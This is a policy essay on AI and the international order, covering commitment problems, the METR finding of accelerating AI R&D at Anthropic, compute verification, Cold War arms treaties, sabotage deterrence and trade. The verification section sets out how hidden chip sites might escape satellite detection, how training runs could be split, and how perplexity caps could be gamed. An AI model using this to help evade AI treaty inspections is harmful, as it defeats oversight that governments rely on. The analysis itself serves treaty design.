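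The examples support a slightly weaker claim, because a disaster does not determine what states will build or when. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, and the more ambitious plan of 1946 had failed while the memory was fresh. Chesterman names an exception, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to phase down the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. There had been no catastrophe, but two years earlier British scientists had reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the alarm helped prompt governments to act, as a disaster might have. It also helped that a few companies made most of the chemicals and expected substitutes to become available. A few companies also make the most advanced AI, but they have no substitute to sell instead.

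Scholars of peaceful change are more hopeful about avoiding war than about building institutions. They think a crisis can help by showing which arrangements have stopped working and by creating political momentum for new ones. But they think today's crises are "wicked", meaning that attempts to solve one tend to make another worse. Without a great war to clear them away, the old institutions are likely to survive because nobody has both the interest and the ability to close them. Some will lose money and attention, while great powers adapt others to serve their spheres of influence.

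He and colleagues describe three peaceful futures. In peaceful coexistence, which they consider the most realistic, states with different systems respect each other's borders and stay out of each other's affairs. In adaptable concerts, changing groups of great and regional powers manage particular problems together. In inclusive governance, which they consider the most remote, companies, experts and other groups share authority with states. Peaceful coexistence needs little or no institutional reform and puts sovereignty ahead of human rights. It would be far better than war, but it would not be a renewed liberal order. A concert could become part of one if democracies led it and accepted its rules themselves, although He and colleagues warn that it could easily turn into an oligarchy.

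A window therefore seems able to open without a war, but the examples suggest that something has to alarm many governments at about the same time. That might be a warning as clear as the ozone hole, or an AI accident that frightened everyone without doing much lasting harm. But nobody can plan for such an accident, and a government could just as easily respond to one by building up its own defences.

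### Why there may be no clear moment to act

The closest thing to such a warning so far came on 5 November 2026 from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading American AI company. The team studied internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

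METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

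This is strong evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. It is not yet an intelligence explosion, since doubling the pace fits two years of progress into one, not decades. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It is far from certain that the acceleration will compound, but diplomats would be unwise to rule it out.

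It is hard to say when the change happened. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided AI is a plausible cause. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August report that the speed-up had not reached a factor of two, but in the private version it put the figure just below two and called a higher one plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought it already had. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing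 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

If the company and its evaluators cannot agree on the date, foreign ministries will find it even harder. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the underlying rate of progress had not changed. The acceleration is much clearer in the unreleased models. The problem is likely to persist, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. This weakens Moorhouse's assumption that the powers share the same information. A government with access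 to a leading laboratory may know that its chances have improved long before its rival does, which gives it a reason to delay.

A gradual process helps diplomacy because it gives governments more time and lets them try small agreements first. If progress became ten times faster, institutions would struggle. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical twentieth century at that speed, in which the UN, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union are all founded in less than eight months, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed the Americans would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within a day.

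But slow change also makes delay look reasonable. In Moorhouse's model, a shift in the odds from 50% to 70% reduces the surplus by less than 5%, while a shift from 90% to 95% reduces it by almost 40%. Governments that waited for better evidence would lose little at first, but the losses would grow quickly once one side was well ahead and had less reason to negotiate.

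## Would the state that leads in AI accept limits and keep to them?

In Ikenberry's theory, the winner accepts limits because it expects its power to decline, but a state that leads in AI may expect to become stronger. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, the lead could widen for years, and a treaty signed now would have to last after its strongest member no longer needed it.

### The commitment problem

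War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so it is odd that governments fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon found just two explanations that work for rational governments. One is that each government knows more than its rival about its own strength and resolve, and has reasons to bluff. The other is the commitment problem, as in the earlier example, where the follower was tempted to break the deal. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains how this problem can lead to war. A declining state knows that any guarantee from a rising rival will be worthless once the rival is dominant, so it may attack while it still can.

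*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds that bargaining breaks down even between states that know everything about each other if power shifts far and fast enough. The rising state can offer its rival everything there is to divide today. It can also credibly promise later concessions, but only those it would still choose to make once it was strong. If these offers are together worth less to the rival than what it could secure by fighting now, it fights.

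In one of Powell's simpler cases, war destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to go up by Δ. If both governments care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight now when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. Suppose the leader's chance of winning is about to rise from 70% to 95%, so Δ is 0.25. The follower then attacks if war would destroy less than a fifth of what is at stake. If war would destroy half or more, no shift in power is large enough to make attacking worthwhile.

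The earlier example of a declining leader can be adapted to show how a rising leader affects a treaty. Its numbers are invented, and neither Fearon nor Powell uses them. Two states again divide gains worth 1.0 now and 1.0 later, and conflict reduces each state's gains by 0.1 per period. This time, the share the leader could take by force rises from 0.7 to 0.95.

| | Leader, now + later | Follower, now + later |
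|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0.60 + 0.85 = 1.45 | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 |
| Steady split | 0.74 + 0.74 = 1.48 | 0.26 + 0.26 = 0.52 |
| Early payment | 0.62 + 0.86 = 1.48 | 0.38 + 0.14 = 0.52 |

The steady split is better for both than having no deal, but it will not last, because in the second period the leader gets 0.74 by keeping it and 0.85 by breaking it. Only a deal that leaves the follower about 0.15 or less in that period will hold. The follower can still do well if the leader gives it more in the first period, as in the last row, where both totals are the same as in the steady split and the leader has no reason to break the deal. But in reality there are many later periods, and the leader cannot compensate the follower for all of them in advance.

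The follower's later share depends on how much it can hurt the leader. If conflict would inflict a loss of *c* on the leader, breaking the deal would leave the leader with 0.95 − *c*, so the follower can keep at most 0.05 + *c*. To keep the 0.26 it gets in the steady split, the follower would need to be able to inflict a loss of 0.21, about twice what the example assumes. A leader will therefore keep to generous terms only if its lead stops growing or other states can still hurt it for breaking them.

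### How large the lead is and whether it could last

The American lead is much larger in chips than in models. *The AI Balance of Power* (Segal) reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how much computing AI chips can do together, and China had 15%. China has only 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI used in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

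A six-month lead becomes more valuable as research accelerates. If research moves twice as fast, the lead equals a year of progress at the old pace, and if it moves ten times as fast, five years. The size of the lead in late 2026 is hard to estimate because the leading laboratories have not released their strongest models.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether such a lead could become permanent without any fighting. If AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can use its output to build more workers, which produce more output. Growth may then speed up as the economy gets larger. In Davidson's illustrative equation, an economy that starts at twice the size of another grows fivefold in the time the smaller one grows by two-thirds, which leaves it six times as large. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate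 growth significantly.

Trade weakens the argument that the leading state could outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if other countries traded freely with each other, they would be the larger bloc and would grow faster. A country has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

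Copying is a more serious obstacle, because the leader has to discover new technologies while other countries can buy, steal or imitate them. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to German factories, and the resulting robots would be in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies try to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group seizes power.

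A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects much less copying. Once AI systems do all the research, no human would know the important secrets, so foreign spies would have nobody to recruit. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Much less copying is plausible for algorithms, but harder to believe for robots and other products, which foreigners can buy and take apart.

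Expanding into space might also make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that was ahead when it became possible to collect the rest could claim most of it before others caught up. Nobody yet knows whether the first country there could keep everyone else out. If the leading country had good reason to think it could, it would have little interest in dividing the energy fairly.

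### What could still restrain a leader

The risk of model theft gives the leading state a strong reason to negotiate early. A trained model is a set of files, and a rival that steals them skips years of work. If the leading state expects this, it may prefer a treaty that gives others some access in exchange for a promise not to steal. But a thief also needs chips to run the model, and a country with a twentieth of the leading state's chips can run only about a twentieth as many copies. Theft also matters less if the leading state is improving its models every few weeks, or if its AI systems become much better at defending its networks.

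The leader depends on other countries for chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of those chips, and three companies, two of them South Korean, make the fast memory they need. These countries could demand a say in how the leader uses AI. But they would lose revenue and perhaps American protection, and the leader could run its existing chips for years. Their leverage should last until the leader can make everything at home, which would require building and testing very complicated factories, even with advanced AI. Forethought observes in its note on world government that China would not benefit if the chip-making countries joined the leader's project.

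The threat of attack may be the most durable restraint. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even superintelligent AI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. A disarming first strike has to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at about the same time, in thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. The target can respond with decoys, random movements and computers with no outside connection. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a country from smuggling bombs into its rival's ports. Fearon points to North Korea, which has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion.

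If he is right, *c* stays enormous whenever the leader threatens something a nuclear power considers vital. Powell's inequality also implies that a premeditated nuclear attack on the leader would be a very bad choice, because the war would destroy far more than half of what the two sides were fighting over.

Fearon's argument has two limits. First, countermeasures take time to build, and he accepts that the speed of adjustment could matter. A country facing ten years of military progress in a single year might not adapt quickly enough, and its government might panic even if its weapons were safe. Second, nuclear threats are credible only when the stakes are very high. China could plausibly threaten nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but hardly to get a fairer tariff or a larger share of solar power in space. Nuclear deterrence can therefore help a follower survive without making the leader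 obey shared rules about trade, courts or space. Some followers, such as Japan and Canada, have no nuclear weapons of their own.

A president may also fear losing power to people at home. Davidson describes how a small group with obedient AI systems could automate the government and take it over. The head of a leading laboratory or a general might be able to do the same. International inspectors, or a treaty requirement that several governments approve dangerous uses, would make a secret takeover harder. The fear of a coup should grow as AI advances, but it restrains only leaders who expect to be the victims. Powell shows that factions can also make war more likely. A ruling faction may choose a war that harms its country if it expects victory to keep it in office, because it would rather have a large share of what is left than risk losing office in peacetime.

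Ideology could still restrain the leading state as its lead grows. Davidson thinks many Americans would dislike cutting off other democracies and making everyone poorer just so the United States could dominate. That reluctance could protect Germany or Japan, but a shared belief in democracy could also unite them with the United States against China. A government's ideology also changes with elections. The Trump administration has disowned the old order, but its successor might think differently.

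Chips, trade and ideology mostly give power to America's democratic partners, while nuclear weapons protect China and Russia. If the United States leads in AI, it therefore has more reason to accept detailed rules with its allies than with its rivals, from whom it mainly needs an agreement not to fight.

### Ways to make the promise hold

No court can force a great power to keep its word. In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, Moorhouse considers several substitutes for court enforcement. He is fairly unsure whether any would work for such a high-stakes deal, but he is more hopeful than not.

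Two powers could agree to grow in step and to retaliate against small violations. If China built more data centres than the agreement allowed, for example, the United States would build the same number. This works only if each side can see what the other is doing, cares about the future, and cannot win by cheating once. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a leader that secretly gains a decisive advantage has nothing to fear from retaliation. In the example above, retaliation could not preserve the steady split in the second period, because the leader already values conflict at 0.85 and the deal at only 0.74. The agreement would have to keep the leader from ever reaching 0.95.

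Governments could instead sign short agreements and renegotiate them, as the Antarctic Treaty allows. That treaty froze its members' territorial claims and let them inspect each other's bases. Members could request a review after thirty years, from 1991. None did, and that year they agreed to ban mining. But no member had become powerful enough to seize the continent, and few had much to gain from trying. If the follower in the example had to renegotiate with a rising leader, it would get only its 0.14 in the second period.

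Governments could also use AI systems to hold themselves to an agreement. Each would put some of its forces, or even its own power grid, under the control of a system that punished any breach. Moorhouse compares this to Dead Hand, the Soviet system for launching a nuclear counterattack if the country's leaders were dead, though an AI could match its response to the size of the violation. The other side would have to confirm that the system worked as described and that the owner could not switch it off or replace it. Even the owner might not be sure of this because, as Scher and colleagues point out, developers train billions of numerical settings whose workings they cannot read, rather than writing an AI's goals line by line. An error in a system that controlled missiles could start a war.

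A jointly built enforcer would be an international military, run by AI and strong enough to defeat any government that broke the agreement. Governments have never trusted such a force, partly because whoever captured it would control the world. The UN could not even get its members to provide the national contingents described in its Charter. Moorhouse hopes that AI systems designed by both sides would be easier to verify and harder to corrupt than human generals. But the leading state would have to give up more than any other, handing its advantage to a machine that had never been tested in a real crisis.

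States can make their promises to each other hold by merging some of their functions. Members of the European Union gave common institutions control of trade policy and much of competition policy, and many gave up their currencies, partly to make war between them unthinkable. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have suggested that rival powers develop the most advanced AI together. Neither side could then get far ahead, and leaving would mean losing the shared laboratories. Europe took decades to merge this much, even with American troops stationed there, and Britain later left anyway. China and the United States trust each other far less and may have only a few years. Joint development is more practical among democracies. Forethought argues that when several governments control an AI project together, the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian.

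The mechanisms can support each other. For example, short agreements would give inspectors time to prove themselves before governments merged anything important. But the most ambitious mechanisms depend on AI that both sides trust, and such AI may arrive only after one side is too far ahead to want a deal.

### What inspectors would have to check

In work discussed by Political Violence at a Glance, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that large, fast shifts in power mostly come from deliberate military investments, such as a nuclear programme. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of attack usually deters it. If they cannot, a government may try to finish in secret, and its rivals may attack on suspicion alone. Verification therefore helps both to catch cheats and to reassure states that would otherwise have reason to strike first.

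Most proposals focus on chips because advanced AI needs thousands of them and only a few factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into watching known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones.

They think the first two are technically possible now. Inspectors with cameras and power meters can watch a declared data centre, rerun parts of a reported training run to see whether the results match, and as a last resort cut the electricity. New chips can be followed from the factory to the data centre, and nobody can build a secret factory for the most advanced ones. Hidden chips are the weak point, because millions of chips already exist. Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, but has located data centres holding only 15% of the total. After further tracing, perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

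Whether a hidden site matters depends on its size and on how much computing a dangerous model needs. The table uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its unit. The last two columns are rough calculations that assume each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

| Chips | Power | Appearance from outside | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
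| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling equipment | 3 days | Under 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Like a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container | Under 10 months | 79 years |

Satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 chips if nobody is hiding them. In one test on satellite images, a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A government that tried hard might hide a site with 10,000 chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out one with 100,000. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than this public research suggests.

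Advanced models need less computing power than many outsiders thought. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) revealed that Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations. The next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous post, called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. Even so, a hidden site with 10,000 chips could train a model on this scale in under ten months if its owners knew Anthropic's methods. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and a single container of chips would be enough for a run of that size.

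Better hardware could help inspectors, but it is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms and finds that the ones an international treaty needs most are the least mature. These include meters inside chips that count operations, cryptographic proof of which training run produced a model, and built-in locks. The paper cites an estimate that meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely, so they would be common between 2032 and 2034 if work began now. Physical inspections, electricity monitoring and the billing records of cloud companies are available today. Software can already recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the owner of the computers cooperates, but researchers have not tested it properly against owners who disguise their work. Companies have also trained modest models across several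 continents, so it could be possible to split a forbidden run among many small sites.

A treaty that slowed research as well as large training runs would also have to check what known laboratories do with their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies log every job and publish audited totals for research into stronger AI, safety work and service to customers. They say their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Governments could also limit how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, which OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed as one measure for pacing. This limit would miss gains from the second stage, when the model learns to solve problems. Companies could also get around it by building a model that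 predicts ordinary text worse than its abilities suggest. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which they say someone could surely build.

Research that needs little computing may be impossible to check reliably. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) treats it as negligible, which makes an audit much simpler. But such research can reduce the number of chips everyone needs, which makes smaller hidden sites dangerous. Scher and colleagues would prohibit it by law. To enforce a ban, governments would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and records of where researchers work, and those sources will disappear if AI systems replace the researchers.

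Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses run on the same systems. An inspector who learned enough to catch a violation would also learn military and commercial secrets. The United States and China could probably verify a limit on very large training runs in declared data centres within a year or two, if both wanted to. Neither country could be confident that the other had no secret site of 10,000 chips, which may already be large enough to matter.

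### Lessons from SALT, START and the ABM Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear forces for decades without trusting each other. In May 1972, they signed SALT I (an interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. They signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in 1991.

| | SALT I interim agreement | ABM Treaty | START I |
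|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Froze the number of long-range missile launchers | Two defended areas each, later one, with 100 interceptors | 6,000 counted warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each |
| Checks | Satellites and other remote monitoring | The same | Satellites, data exchanges and on-site inspections |
| End | Expired in 1977, though both sides kept observing it | The United States withdrew in 2002 | Expired in 2009, and its successor expired in February 2026 |

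SALT worked with very little trust because satellites could count missile silos. But the limit applied to launchers, and both sides fitted several warheads to each missile, so the number of warheads rose sharply. A limit on computing power would similarly tempt states to get more from each chip. START closed much of the gap in SALT by counting warheads and letting inspectors look inside missiles. The Soviet government refused such inspections for most of the Cold War and accepted them only in its last years, when it was weaker and much more open.

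The ABM Treaty limited missile defences so that the United States and the Soviet Union would each remain vulnerable to the other's missiles and neither could hope to win a nuclear war. Moorhouse thinks an AI agreement could likewise preserve each side's ability to disable the other's systems. The treaty lasted thirty years, but its end fits the commitment problem. By 2001 the Soviet Union was gone, the United States was far ahead, and President George W. Bush wanted missile defences, so he gave the six months' notice the treaty required and withdrew. Russia could do little at the time. Fearon notes that the withdrawal seems to have contributed to Russia's later work on weapons that missile defences cannot stop, including a nuclear-powered torpedo. That work left the United States worse off, but it came too late to affect the decision to withdraw.

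All three treaties began between rivals of roughly equal nuclear strength. A few hidden missiles would not have changed either side's ability to destroy the other, so neither side needed perfect verification. An AI agreement would need much better verification if a small hidden project could put its owner permanently ahead. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive, a hidden AI project would matter less, and imperfect inspections may be enough.

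### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think AI powers may restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that any state close to dominating the others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. A rival could corrupt a training run, cut off a data centre's electricity or, in the extreme, bomb the building. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the great powers. In the earlier example, sabotage would stop the leader from reaching 0.95.

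The threat of attack is clearest when a project sits in one huge, visible data centre. It weakens if the work is spread over many sites or moved underground, and bombs cannot destroy an algorithm that researchers have copied elsewhere. A rival would also find it hard to know when to act. Anthropic and METR disagreed for months about whether one company had passed a threshold, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than either of them. A rival that acted too early would start a conflict over an ordinary product, but if it waited, it might be too late.

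Sabotage that destroys little can also make conflict more likely. In Powell's inequality, a state attacks when the fighting would destroy little compared with the shift in power it prevents. A cyberattack destroys much less than a nuclear war, so governments will be more tempted to try it, perhaps repeatedly, and the victim may respond with something worse. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, adds that the victim may not know who carried out covert sabotage, which makes it hard to deter attacks by threatening punishment. He also considers protecting data centres and offering rivals benefits, such as shared technology, so that they have less reason to attack.

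Fearon doubts that the first country to build advanced AI could conquer a nuclear-armed rival. If it couldn't, the rival would not need to risk war to stop it. This is a good argument against bombing data centres in 2026, but governments act on what they fear. Mueller thinks a government could attack just because it mistakenly believed a rival would soon be able to destroy its nuclear weapons in a first strike.

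Sabotage is more useful as a last resort to back up an agreement than as a replacement for one. A government that can send inspectors to a suspicious data centre has less reason to attack it, and the possibility of attack gives the owner a reason to admit the inspectors. Without an agreement, the threat of sabotage protects only the few states able to carry it out, and it doesn't keep trade open or give weaker countries a say.

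## Would trade and democracy still support a liberal order?

Inspections and threats might stop rivals from fighting over AI, but the postwar order also lasted because its members had reasons to want it. They gained from trading with one another. Most of the core members were also democracies, whose governments had to listen to workers partly because they needed them in factories and armies. Advanced AI could weaken both democracy and the incentive to trade, even if every state kept its treaties.

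### Open trade with protection at home

Open trade usually makes a country richer overall, but it puts some people out of work. Before 1914 most governments did little for them. Under the gold standard, which tied currencies to gold, a country that imported too much had to let wages and employment fall until its goods were cheap enough to sell abroad. In the 1930s, by contrast, governments shut out imports to protect their workers.

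After 1945 governments wanted open trade without mass unemployment. In *International regimes, transactions, and change*, a 1982 article, the political scientist John Ruggie called their solution "embedded liberalism". Governments would lower trade barriers together, but each would keep enough control of its economy to protect its people from the worst effects. The article's best-known passage describes a multilateralism "predicated upon domestic interventionism", and Ruggie and a co-author repeat the passage in *The Principles of Embedded Liberalism*.

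Some of the protection came from international rules. Bretton Woods allowed capital controls, and the 1947 trade agreement let governments raise a tariff temporarily if a surge of imports seriously injured an industry. Governments provided the rest at home through unemployment insurance, pensions and public services. A Lancashire mill worker could still lose his job to foreign competition, but he would have some income and free healthcare while he looked for another.

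In *Embedded Liberalism Compromise*, Ruggie wrote that this compact was weakening throughout the West by the 1990s. He noted that even the *Financial Times*, a business newspaper, had used its 1993 Christmas editorial to raise concerns about the economic security of the middle classes and the poor. By then, companies could move money and factories abroad, which made them harder to tax. According to research by Edward Mansfield and Nita Rudra, cited in Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), digital technology then greatly increased business between rich and developing countries, losses from outsourcing built up in the rich ones, and support for multilateral cooperation fell there.

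The erosion matters because angry voters in the hegemon can undo an order that most other members still want, as happened in 2025. A new settlement would need its own version of the compact, which might have to protect far more people. AI could threaten office workers in every country at once, whereas imports mostly hurt particular industries and towns.

### One threat to both supports

*AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (2026), a post, argues that AI could end the dependence on other people and countries that sustains both democracy and international rules. In its account, elites share power with workers because they need their labour, and strong states follow shared rules because they gain from trade. Both reasons would disappear if AI did the work and the leading country could make nearly everything more cheaply than anyone else. The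 argument is fairly speculative, by the post's own description.

A great power can follow a maritime or a continental strategy. A maritime power grows rich by trading, so it wants safe sea lanes, predictable rules and prosperous customers. Nineteenth-century Britain is the classic example. A continental power relies on its own territory and resources and benefits much less from rules that bind everyone. The Soviet Union came close to this. The United States has mostly behaved like a maritime power since 1945, but with enough robots, energy and computing power it could behave like a continental one. It would then have less reason to maintain general rules and could make separate deals with whichever countries had something it wanted.

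The arguments about trade and democracy should be tested separately, because a country could stop needing foreign suppliers long before its government stopped needing its citizens, or vice versa.

### What a much poorer partner is worth

A country has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than other countries do, so it can have one even if it is worse at making everything. The post's claim that an overwhelming lead in productivity would erode other countries' comparative advantage is therefore not quite right.

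Suppose a day's work in the leading country produces either 100 machines or 100 coats, while a day's work in a poorer partner produces either 1 machine or 4 coats. The leader is 100 times as productive at machines and 25 times as productive at coats. But the leader gives up one machine for each coat it makes, while the partner gives up only a quarter of a machine. Both therefore gain if they trade two coats for one machine. The leader gets two coats for a machine instead of one, and the partner gets a machine for two coats instead of four.

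If the leader then becomes ten times as productive at both goods, the same trade still benefits both countries, but the partner's coats are worth only a tenth as much relative to the leader's economy. Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, similarly expects Japanese machines or Milanese suits to be worth a shrinking share of the world economy. Comparative advantage means that a poor country can always find something to sell, but it doesn't guarantee that the buyer would lose much if the trade stopped.

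How much the leader would lose without trade depends on how much its partners can sell and how much more it would cost the leader to make the same goods itself. The table assumes that the rest of the world sells a third of its output to the leader, which is a generous figure. Each entry is the extra cost of making those imports at home, as a share of the leader's income.

| Leader's share of world output | Imports cost 20% more to make at home | Twice as much | Ten times as much |
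|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.7% | 33% | More than its whole income |
| 70% | 2.9% | 14% | More than its whole income |
| 90% | 0.7% | 3.7% | 33% |
| 99% | 0.07% | 0.3% | 3% |

A leader with 70% of world output still has a good reason to keep its trading partners happy. If breaking the rules would raise its income by 10%, the threat of losing trade would deter it as long as its imports would cost at least 70% more to make at home. For a leader with 99% of world output, they would have to cost about 31 times as much. The extra cost of making ordinary goods at home could be close to zero, because a very large economy that still makes most of its own coats will pay foreigners about what a coat costs it to make. Nearly all the benefit of trade then goes to the small partner, which depends heavily on the leader even though the leader hardly depends on it.

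A country that makes 1% of the world's output could still have great influence if it were the only maker of an essential good, such as the machines that print advanced chips. Forethought's Tom Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third, because no country can make everything that modern industry needs. That loss would be far larger than any in the bottom row of the table. But the leader could avoid most of it by replacing foreign suppliers one at a time. If its economy were doubling every few weeks, even a sudden break might set it back by only a few weeks.

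Minerals and energy may give their owners power for longer than chip-making machines would, because AI can help the leading country design its own machines but cannot create cobalt. AI can still reduce the need for imported minerals by finding substitutes, improving recycling and making poorer deposits worth mining. A mineral exporter would keep some influence, but probably less than a country that was the only supplier of a machine nobody else yet understood.

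Trade could also become less valuable even if no country pulls far ahead. Much of today's trade exists because wages differ between countries. If robots do the work, making shoes in Ohio may cost no more than making them in Vietnam, and the United States would have less reason to import them. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) adds that AI could change which goods each country is best at producing, and could do so faster than governments can renegotiate tariffs. The paper suggests that governments may then care less about getting the cheapest goods and more about securing essential ones. Countries would keep trading in minerals, specialised equipment and new inventions, but might do so through quotas and reserved suppliers.

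### How an economy could reach 99%

The bottom row of the table matters only if one country could get that far ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, models how this could happen. In the model, two economies compete over 20 years, and the first to develop AGI gets a head start of between 3 and 24 months. Better AI leads to wider use, which produces data and income that can be used to improve the AI further and buy more hardware. The follower tries to catch up by copying the leader and investing.

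Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. The gap tended to close in about a fifth of the runs. The leader's income grew to at least 100 times the follower's in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital adjusted. If the two had equal populations, the leader would then have about 99% of their combined output.

Sytsma makes clear that these percentages are not probabilities. They depend heavily on one assumption, the rate at which a lead in technology shrinks or grows by itself. Each run used a rate drawn at random from between −0.3 and 0.5 a year, so in more than 60% of runs a lead tended to grow. Those runs produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps. Only about one in twenty of the runs in which a lead tended to shrink reached such a gap. The model is therefore good evidence that a lasting intelligence explosion in one country could produce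 a dominant economy, but weak evidence that this will happen.

It also assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work, and it leaves out trade in goods. Trade could change the result in either direction, because a follower that could buy excellent AI services might grow quickly or might stop trying to develop its own. Davidson expects fierce competition between American AI companies to leave much of the gain with foreign customers, such as German manufacturers. A single company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of that gain. So whether partners stay rich enough to matter may depend partly on competition policy in the leading country.

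Economists have not settled how fast AI would make economies grow. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys their models and calls the results "radically assumption-sensitive". Predicted growth depends heavily on whether a few tasks stay hard to automate and hold back the rest of the economy. In the models, wages rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to AGI, depending on the scenario.

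Gains from trade were probably never the main reason for American restraint, which is a further difficulty for the post. In the late 1940s imports were worth only about 3% or 4% of American output. According to *The Balance of Global Public and Private Power*, the realist Kenneth Waltz thought economic interdependence was "always a marginal affair", and even more so when a few large economies dominated. The United States rebuilt its partners largely because it feared the Soviet Union and another depression. A leading country that gained little from trade could therefore still accept limits if it needed its partners for something else. But a country with 99% of world output would hardly need its partners' soldiers or customers.

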